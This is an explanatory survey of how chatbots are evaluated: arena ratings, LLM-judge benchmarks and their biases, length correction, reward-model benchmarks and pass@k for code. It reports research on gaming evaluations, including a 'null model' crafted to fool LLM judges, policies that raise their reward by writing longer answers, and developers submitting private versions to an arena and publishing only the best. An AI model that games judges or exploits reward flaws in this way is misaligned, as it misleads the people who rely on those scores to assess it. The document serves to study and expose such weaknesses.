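Chatbot Arena, the website behind the Arena 140K dataset, has no fixed prompts and no baseline. Visitors vote on answers to their own prompts. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Bradley-Terry model turns these votes into ratings. Each model gets a single score for all prompts, whereas a reward model scores each answer. The fitted scores make the recorded votes as probable as possible, and they also predict the result for two models that no visitor compared. Leaderboards usually rescale the scores to resemble chess ratings, so that a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

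The site shows some pairs more often than others, because votes on uncertain comparisons settle the ranking faster. The fit corrects for this by giving more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs. Each score has a confidence interval, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own.

A single score doesn't show how a model's performance varies by topic. In a small test with an LLM judge and 30 prompts per topic, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B Chat on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python, but only 53% of prompts about films. A rating therefore depends on what visitors ask. Chiang and colleagues expect most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers. The visitors' votes measure helpfulness rather than safety.

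People's choices between two answers have been more stable over time than their judgments of whether either is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual visitors became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. But among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed level. Voters who chose "both are bad" in 2023 were therefore applying a lower standard than those who chose it in 2024.

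### Three automatic benchmarks and one arena

Arena votes arrive too slowly for a developer who wants to test a new version every day, so researchers built automatic substitutes. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. AlpacaEval 2 uses simpler instructions, typical of requests to an early chatbot demo (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). Arena-Hard started from 200,000 arena prompts, from which GPT-4 Turbo selected those that were specific, complex and technically demanding (Li, Chiang and colleagues, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024).

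| Benchmark | Prompts | Judge | Score | Rank correlation with the arena | Pairs of models separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | GPT-4 | Usually a grade out of 10 | 0.90 | 23% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 0.92 | 83% |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate against an early GPT-4 | 0.93 | 87% |
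| Chatbot Arena | Whatever visitors type | Visitors | Bradley-Terry rating | – | 86% |

The last two columns give Li and colleagues' measurements on 20 leading models of April 2024. Two models count as separated when the 95% confidence intervals of their scores do not overlap. MT-Bench ranks the models in roughly the right order, but its scores are so noisy that it separates fewer than a quarter of the pairs. Li and colleagues also report 98.6% agreement between Arena-Hard and human votes, but only for votes on the arena's harder English prompts.

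A rank correlation also depends on which models it covers. Dubois and colleagues report 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval across 38 models, from very weak to very strong. The benchmark's correlation is 0.92 across Li and colleagues' 20 leading models, which are harder to rank.

Agreement on individual verdicts is lower than these correlations suggest. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with expert labellers, mostly graduate students, on 85% of first-turn comparisons when Zheng and colleagues left out ties. The labellers agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. GPT-4's agreement with people also rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models of very different quality. Two policies trained from the same starting model are often closely matched, so an LLM judge is least reliable on the comparisons that matter most for testing a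 training method.

Arena visitors make mistakes too. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge 160 comparisons that visitors had already judged, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts online. Visitors agreed with individual students 73–83% of the time, while the students agreed with one another 79–90% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the gap to visitors overlooking errors.

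The separation figures in the table are a poor guide to how well these benchmarks separate the models of 2026. GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in 2023, which already left almost no room for better models to score higher. AlpacaEval 2 and the original Arena-Hard compare every model with a 2023 version of GPT-4. The strongest current models should beat those baselines on nearly every prompt, so their win rates would cluster near 100%. These benchmarks can still separate small research models. Developers can also use Arena-Hard's method to build a replacement with a stronger baseline, since selecting from 200,000 prompts cost only about $500.

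An arena has no such ceiling because it compares new models with one another on new prompts, so it is the best suited of the four to separating today's leading models. Arenas are also used for specialised work. *DSArena* (2026) collects votes on complete data-analysis reports, and earlier arenas cover code completion and questions about scientific literature.

### What sways an LLM judge

To measure the effect of answer order, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, then had language models judge the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and in most of the other cases it chose whichever answer came first. Anthropic's Claude-v1 was consistent only 24% of the time. The comparisons were difficult, since people could not always tell the answers apart either.

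*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested newer judges on long answers to "how" and "why" questions. Its dataset holds 1.3 million human comparisons covering 300,000 questions. Two of its three sources together supply about 50,000 comparisons, so nearly all of the 1.3 million must come from the third, a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts. In that collection, a comment counts as preferred if it scored higher than an earlier one. Most labels therefore record upvotes rather than one person's choice between two answers.

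For their tests, the researchers sampled 5,074 pairs, about 70% from the Reddit and Stack Exchange collection. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 69% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout both agreed 68% of the time. A simple statistical model also reached 68% using nine features of the answers, some of which came from language models. Coherence and completeness had the most weight in that model, and factual accuracy had little. The low agreement may partly reflect noise in the upvotes rather than the judges' mistakes.

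Reversing the order of the answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout by about two percentage points and barely changed GPT-4o's. This test can miss order effects, because a judge can reverse many verdicts and still get the same number right. GPT-4o gave circular verdicts, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in 4.7% of the cases tested, compared with 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Misspelling a few important words in the answers cut GPT-4o's accuracy by about a tenth, even though the meaning was still clear.

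Formatting can raise a score as well. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. They then added terms for length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model to estimate quality separately from style. With this correction, Llama scored 39.8 with the instruction and 41.7 without it.

The evidence that judges favour their own answers is weaker. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percentage points higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 points higher. But GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and they considered the data too limited to settle the question. In Dubois and colleagues' comparison, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus gave it 32.7% and 28.2%. Even so, all three judges ranked GPT-4 Turbo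 first, Claude 3 Opus second and Mistral Large third. Li and colleagues found that combining the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced this bias and produced a ranking closer to the arena's than either judge did alone.

A judge may also accept a wrong answer. In 20 trials on mathematics questions, GPT-4 did so 14 times, although it could solve at least some of the questions when asked directly. The count fell to 6 when it was told to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it was given a solution it had written separately. On *JudgeBench* (2024), where one of the two answers is objectively correct, GPT-4o scored only 56.6% with Arena-Hard's judging instructions. A judge like this could easily prefer the commented loop that fails on negative numbers. Today's models are much better at mathematics and code, but reading a program still provides less evidence of whether it works than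 running it.

### Correcting for length

The best-documented bias of LLM judges is a preference for longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge on AlpacaEval 2, also favored longer answers. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

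Some newer judges have a smaller bias toward longer answers. In Jahan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o disagreed with the human label by choosing the longer answer in 248 cases and the shorter one in 171. For Llama 4 Scout, the split was 232 to 199. These counts are only a rough guide because they depend on how often people preferred the longer answer.

The simplest correction compares long and short answers separately. Suppose a model's answer is longer than the baseline's on 80 of 100 prompts and shorter on 20. It wins 65% of the first group and 40% of the second:

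| Group | Pairs | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer is longer | 80 | 52 | 65% |
| Model's answer is shorter | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All pairs together | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Both groups weighted equally | – | – | 52.5% |

The raw win rate is 60% because the model usually writes the longer answer. Giving the groups equal weight reduces it to 52.5% but also makes the result less stable, since each short answer now counts four times as much as each long one. Changing one verdict among the short answers moves the score by 2.5 percentage points.

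AlpacaEval 2 uses a regression instead. For each model, Dubois and colleagues fit the judge's verdicts with

$$P(\text{model's answer wins}) = \sigma\big(a + b\tanh(d) + c\,g_x\big)$$

Here a is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, and g_x is how difficult prompt x is for the baseline. The constants b and c measure how strongly length and difficulty affect the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less and less. The corrected win rate is the average predicted probability over all prompts with the length term set to zero.

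With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% with concise answers to 51.6% with detailed ones. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Weighting the two groups equally raised the correlation only to 0.95.

Both corrections assume that the remaining difference between long and short answers is due to length, which may be false. In the example above, the 20 short answers might all be replies to hard mathematics questions that the model could not solve. The subject would then explain the 40%, and the correction would wrongly lower the model's score. The regression includes prompt difficulty partly for this reason, but it can adjust only for the factors its terms capture.

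A longer answer can also be better because it includes more useful content. A travel plan that covers all seven days is better than one that stops after three. For the list function, a longer answer might warn that `max(numbers)` fails on an empty list. If a model wins because its answers include such details, a length correction removes part of a real improvement. The formula uses only the difference in length, so it can't separate useful detail from padding. It is therefore useful to report the raw win rate, the corrected one and the average length together.

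A model can get a high length-corrected score and still write long answers. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 account by a team training open models, describes PPO-trained models that scored well on length-controlled AlpacaEval but were "extremely yappy". The correction estimates how a model would score if its answers were as long as the baseline's, but users still get the full-length answers.

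### Length in preference training

Training can exploit the same bias. In OpenAI's early work on summaries, length explained about a third of the trained model's advantage. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect in 7-billion-parameter Llama models trained with PPO on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human-labelled answers, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

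To see how much of the improvement came from length, one study grouped answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Better scores at the same length accounted for only 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on a set of model-labelled conversations, and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange. The preference labels favoured longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 56% of the WebGPT labels, but the scores from the reward model trained on them had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

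The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. An LLM-based evaluator compared the resulting policies with the SFT model:

| Dataset | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 58% | 59% |
| Model-labelled conversations | 63% | 64% |

The length reward, which contained no information about quality, therefore did about as well as a trained reward model. The evaluator's possible bias towards long answers cannot fully explain this result. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length reward averaged only 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight SFT answers gave 141 tokens but a win rate of just 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding and so pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers.

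They also tried to remove the length bias. Balancing the Stack Exchange data by length led to answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203, and these answers beat standard PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same step left the reward model's accuracy close to chance. No fix worked on all three datasets.

Later evidence suggests the problem extended well beyond these experiments. When Dubois and colleagues applied length control to the AlpacaEval leaderboard in 2024, the largest losses were among open models that had gone through preference training, while several versions of GPT-4 and Claude rose. They also describe newer training methods that separate the reward for length from the reward for content, including a version for DPO. These results are from 2023 and 2024, so they show what can go wrong but not how much current models depend on length.

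### High scores for useless answers

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gives every prompt the same irrelevant answer, designed to manipulate the judge. The null model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, higher than GPT-4's score in 2023. Correcting for length did not stop the attack because it did not rely on ordinary wordiness.

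Correcting for length can also create a new weakness by inflating the scores of very short answers. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. A simple version of their regression attributed the losses to short length and raised the win rate to 25.9%. When they limited how much the length term could explain, the rate fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

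Both experiments show that a high automatic score is weak evidence of quality if nobody has read a sample of the answers, especially when the model was trained to score well with the same judge. The cheating was deliberate in both, so they don't show that ordinary training leads to it.

### The dispute over arena submissions

Human voting avoids tricks aimed at an LLM judge, but developers can still choose which results the public sees. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Several researchers on the paper worked at Cohere, which also submits models to the arena.

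If a developer submits several versions of a model and keeps only the highest rating, that rating will be too high on average, even if the versions are equally good, because every rating contains some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had an uncertainty of about 20 points, which easily explains the difference, but a developer who kept the higher rating instead of the lower one would gain four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

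The size of the advantage is less clear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, replies that the numbers behind the 100-point claim are unrelated to the arena. The Decoder reports that LMArena also disputes that submitting several versions automatically brings an advantage, and says it tries to meet every developer's request for testing.

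The operators also objected to a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, and gave 40.9% instead. The figures differ mostly because of what counts as open. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the arena's data and models with downloadable weights another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to the operators' number.

The operators responded to criticism of selective submission by saying that they publish a score only for the version a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this misses the main point, since a company can still use private scores to choose which version to release. New votes after the release would gradually remove the part of the advantage that came from luck, but not the part that came from choosing the version arena visitors like best, which may not be the best version for other users.

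Access to arena data can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of arena data, keeping the total training budget fixed. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9% but brought little benefit on other tasks.

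## Do reward-model benchmarks predict the result of training?

Win rates and arena ratings measure a policy after training. A reward-model benchmark tests the reward model beforehand. The reward model scores stored answers, and its accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer gets the highest score. If accuracy predicted how training turns out, developers could compare dozens of reward models and train a policy with only the best one.

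A benchmark that predicted the result of training would save a lot of computing time. Scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes about eight minutes. Each PPO run by the same researchers took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. Testing the reward model separately also makes faults easier to find. When a trained policy does badly, its answers alone don't show whether the reward model or the optimisation caused the problem, as Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*.

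### What RewardBench 2 contains

The first RewardBench offers two answers per prompt, so guessing scores 50%, and by late 2024 good reward models scored above 90%. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, nearly all with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased messages from real chatbot users. Malik and colleagues also checked that none of the prompts appear in 20 widely used tests of language models. A benchmark that shared prompts with those tests could predict their results for that reason alone.

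| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer good | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program tested the rule |
| Mathematics | 183 | Its result is correct | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check |
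| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that a written rubric says to decline | GPT-4o applied the rubric, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question the user asked | They made the bad answers by altering the question |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | They wrote and checked the examples by hand |

Unlike the other domains, Ties uses prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one. The gap between correct and wrong answers should also be wider than the gap between the correct answers it scores highest and lowest. Otherwise, training could push a policy towards always answering "red". The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, and Ties has far fewer prompts than Focus, so each Ties prompt counts nearly five times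 as much as a Focus prompt.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best one Malik and colleagues list, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, scored 84.1% overall, with 98.4% on Focus but only 66.3% on precise instruction following. Part of the extra difficulty comes from the four-answer format. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% in that format but 90.1% in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which split each group of four into three pairs and left out Ties.

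### Choosing answers and training policies

Malik and colleagues checked whether the benchmark predicts a reward model's success at two jobs. One is best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the one to keep. They had one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. They then calculated how well the policy would have done if each of 113 reward models had picked its answers. Benchmark scores and best-of-16 results had a correlation of 0.87.

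This result depends partly on the choice of policy. The researchers chose a weaker policy because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the reward model's choice made less difference. The 0.87 therefore doesn't show how well the benchmark would predict results for a much stronger policy.

Reward models are also used in training. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on the same SFT model with 17 different reward models and averaged each policy's results over nine tests. The SFT model scored 54.1 before PPO, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3.

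| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and training prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same family and prompts, but low benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same family, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

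Among the nine reward models in the top row, the benchmark score had almost no relation to the result of training. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one that scored 68.5 produced a policy that scored 59.8. The reward model with the highest score of all, 72.6, was also the best at picking answers, but PPO with it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. That reward model was built on a different post-trained model from the one that became the policy. The researchers tried another KL penalty setting for these mismatched reward models, and the gap remained.

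The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about 0.7 across all 17 runs, but it drops to about 0.2 without the run that used the worst reward model, which scored 6.1 and ruined the policy trained with it. The benchmark is therefore useful for rejecting very bad reward models but not for ranking decent ones. The PPO results also come from each run's best checkpoint over several settings, which can hide a reward model that damages the policy later in training.

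Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with four other benchmark scores, including the first RewardBench. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the reward model.

### Why the two jobs differ

In best-of-N sampling, the policy stays the same and the reward model only has to rank a few of the policy's ordinary answers. PPO keeps training the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike the early ones. PPO can also reward answers that benefit from the same reward-model flaw thousands of times, whereas in best-of-N the flaw might affect one choice.

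Wen, Lou and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to test whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models from the same starting model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each one served in turn as the gold reward model, which stands in for true human preference, while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes. They then measured the share of the possible improvement in gold reward that optimizing against each substitute achieved. The substitute's accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with that share for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. The 90 pairings for PPO are based on only ten separately trained policies.

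Test pairs that matched a middling answer with a poor one best predicted best-of-N results, while pairs that matched an excellent answer with a middling one were more useful for predicting PPO results, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards the top of the quality range. Having the policy write the test answers did not consistently improve the predictions. Testing on five answers per prompt instead of two slightly raised the rank correlation with PPO results, from 0.64 to 0.67.

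### Accuracy and the spread of scores

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but PPO also uses their size. It raises the probability of an answer according to how far its score exceeds the average, so it learns slowly from answers with nearly equal scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread with the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers:

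$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's answers to prompt x. Suppose a policy writes three versions of the list function equally often, and two reward models score them on the same scale from −1 to 1:

| Program | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| `max(numbers)` | 0.52 | 0.9 |
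| A correct loop that is hard to read | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| The commented loop that fails on negative numbers | 0.50 | 0.5 |

If the table lists the programs from best to worst, A ranks all three pairs correctly and B ranks only two correctly. But A scores `max(numbers)` just 0.01 above average, because most of the range in its scores comes from answers that this policy almost never writes. B scores it 0.33 above average, so PPO will shift probability to the best program much faster with B, despite B's mistake.

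A is the better choice for best-of-N. It always keeps the best program in the sample, whereas B keeps the buggy loop whenever the sample contains both loops but not `max(numbers)`. Any reward model with perfect accuracy is optimal for best-of-N.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time PPO-like training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least a constant times the variance to the power −1/3. The variance is about 930 times smaller for A than for B, so A's minimum time is about ten times longer. The bound applies to any reward, including true quality. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, they proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. They also proved that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy being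 trained.

The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with six reward models and measured the results with a gold reward model. Before comparing the reward models, they put them all on a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten would multiply the variance by 100 without making a reward model any better. One of the six ranked answers exactly as the gold model did but gave scores that were closer together. It improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models, which ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly.

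After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because one of the six reward models was built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, the gold reward stops rising sooner and may fall. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, training with the model whose scores had the widest spread raised those scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and the gold reward did not improve as a result.

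These results suggest that the Llama-based reward models may have failed in the RewardBench 2 experiments because they scored the Tulu policy's answers too close together. However, the models may also have ranked those answers badly, and the PPO results cannot separate the two causes. The Ties domain tests the spacing of scores, but only on stored answers, so a developer would still need to measure the spacing on answers from the policy they plan to train.

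### Testing with human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to check whether reward-model benchmarks predict the result of training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs of answers with votes from Chatbot Arena. The other has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all from tests where answers can be checked, for example by running a program.

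They then trained nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, each using a different reward model. Llama generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer that the reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and a randomly selected one became the rejected answer. Arena visitors cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and three unmodified Llama models.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the policies' arena ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. Using accuracy on each reward model's weaker categories instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness during training. How closely a reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots matched the arena's ranking had almost no relation to training success. A reward model can rank chatbots correctly on average and still misjudge many of the individual answers that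 DPO learns from.

Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the arena ratings. Frick and colleagues had chosen popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, so this finding concerns differences among top models and doesn't show that a low score is harmless. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, the two reward models that produced the worst policies were among the three with the lowest scores on the first RewardBench.

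With only nine policies, the correlation of 0.77 is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The differences between policies were also small. The best reached a rating of 1216, while four ended slightly below the starting model's 1178, though within its margin of error. PPE also has an advantage over RewardBench in this comparison because its human votes and the final ratings both come from arena visitors. Frick and colleagues note that they tested only one starting model and only DPO, and that PPO might need different qualities in a reward model.

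### Checking the reasons for a verdict

Many newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Such a model might correctly choose `max(numbers)` over a buggy loop, but only because `max(numbers)` is shorter. A policy trained on many verdicts like this could learn to write short programs instead of correct ones.

Lai and colleagues compared two reward models that give reasons for their verdicts, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which matched 74.1% and 74.7% of the labels in HelpSteer3-Preference. They used each one to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of mathematics, coding and general tasks, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. Although the reward models were about equally accurate, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

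To measure this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons, based on the human labellers' comments where these existed. Gemini then judged whether each reward model had found the same decisive point, and its judgements closely matched people's in a check of 53 cases. The researchers' stricter score counts a verdict as correct only if both the choice and the reason are right. On the HelpSteer3 data, the trained policies' average results had a correlation of 0.366 with label accuracy and 0.947 with the stricter score. Results on RewardBench 2 and PPE were similar.

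The contrast rests on only seven trained policies, including the one that collapsed. When recalculated without that policy, the HelpSteer3 correlations are about 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. Checking reasons therefore has better support as a way to catch a dangerous reward model than as a way to rank ordinary ones, though the evidence for catching one comes from a single collapse. Two of the seven reward models had also been trained to give matching reasons, so the comparison partly tests the researchers' own training method. Those two produced the best policies. At 14 billion parameters, training on reasons led to an average result of 61.7, compared with 59.4 for training on labels alone.

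### Preferences that differ between people

In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the right answer depends on the user, whereas a single accuracy score is based on one right answer for everyone. Each of the benchmark's 2,830 pairs of answers comes with one user's question, past questions and personal criteria for a good answer. A language model wrote the chosen answer to meet those criteria and the rejected answer to avoid them. Human raters gave both high marks for factual accuracy and helpfulness, but on the personal criteria the chosen answers averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

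The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72% and 76% depending on the topic. It scored 98–99% when the prompt included the user's criteria, so the hard part is working out what the user wants. But most of the main results come from reward models that were given no information about the user, and adding the raw history of past questions lowered their scores.

Ma and colleagues' evidence does not support their claim that accuracy on their benchmark is a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. They compared only six reward models, using a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, and found rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. These are higher than the correlations for earlier personalised benchmarks, but with six reward models a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The reward model with the lowest accuracy, a 1.8-billion-parameter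 model that did little better than chance, produced the second-best policy. The researchers defend the rankings by noting that they measured each accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs, which makes the accuracies precise but doesn't add reward models or policies to the comparison.

General benchmarks have a similar problem with specialised subjects. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, reports a rank correlation of 0.63 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results on counselling replies, just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.067). It scored the replies by their similarity to a counsellor's reference answer, a rough measure of good counselling.

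Developers have had the same problem in larger projects. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better Arena-Hard results after training. The size of the reward model mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer lengths were much more stable, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher. On coding tests, the choice of reward model changed the results by less than 1%.

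## What do code-generation benchmarks measure?

Arena votes, LLM verdicts and reward-model scores are all judgements of an answer's quality. Evaluators can also test a program by running it on an input and comparing its output with the correct one, so the result need not depend on the people or models that supplied the preference labels. Long comments, for example, may please a labeller but won't help a program pass a test, because they don't change its output.

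Researchers often build preference pairs for code by running programs against tests and labelling the ones that pass as chosen. A benchmark is an independent check on a policy trained this way only if it uses different problems and different tests. Without the full set of tests, for example, Wen and colleagues would have missed that their training barely improved correctness.

### From a problem statement to a verdict

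*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems written by OpenAI researchers. One of the problems is the list function from the earlier examples. The policy receives the function's name, a sentence asking for the largest number in a list, and two worked examples, then writes the rest of the function. The evaluator's software runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage, and stops it if it takes too long. Hidden tests call the function and compare its output with the expected values. The program passes only if it gets every test right.

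Suppose a small policy writes ten programs for this problem. Three are correct, and seven have the `best = 0` bug. HumanEval has only two tests for the problem, and the largest numbers in them are 3 and 124, so all ten programs pass. With a third test using −5, −2 and −9, only the three correct programs would pass.

### Pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to sample k programs per problem and count the problems where at least one passes every test, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead sample a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and calculate

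$$\text{pass@}k = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The lower binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose k of the n programs, and the upper one counts the choices that contain only failures. Their ratio is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n all fail. One minus this ratio is the chance that at least one passes, and the benchmark score is the average of that chance over all problems.

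If three of ten programs pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

The formula above is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero, because any five of the ten programs are a fair sample of five from the policy. A simpler calculation takes the observed 30% as the true success rate and gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83, but this method's estimates are too low on average.

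Pass@1 measures how reliable a single attempt is, while pass@k for a large k measures whether the policy can find a correct program at all. If a policy solves each of a benchmark's two problems half the time, its pass@1 is 0.5 and its pass@10 is 0.999. If training then makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, pass@1 stays at 0.5 but pass@10 falls to 0.5. Training that makes a policy's answers less varied can therefore reduce pass@10 while leaving pass@1 unchanged or raising it.

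### Ten submissions from a thousand programs

Programming competitions usually publish a few example tests and keep the rest hidden. DeepMind's AlphaCode project (2022) used this split to define the measure 10@1k. The policy generates 1,000 programs, the evaluator discards those that fail the public tests, and a selection procedure submits 10 of the remaining programs to the hidden tests. The problem counts as solved if any of the 10 passes. Xu and colleagues used this measure for competition problems.

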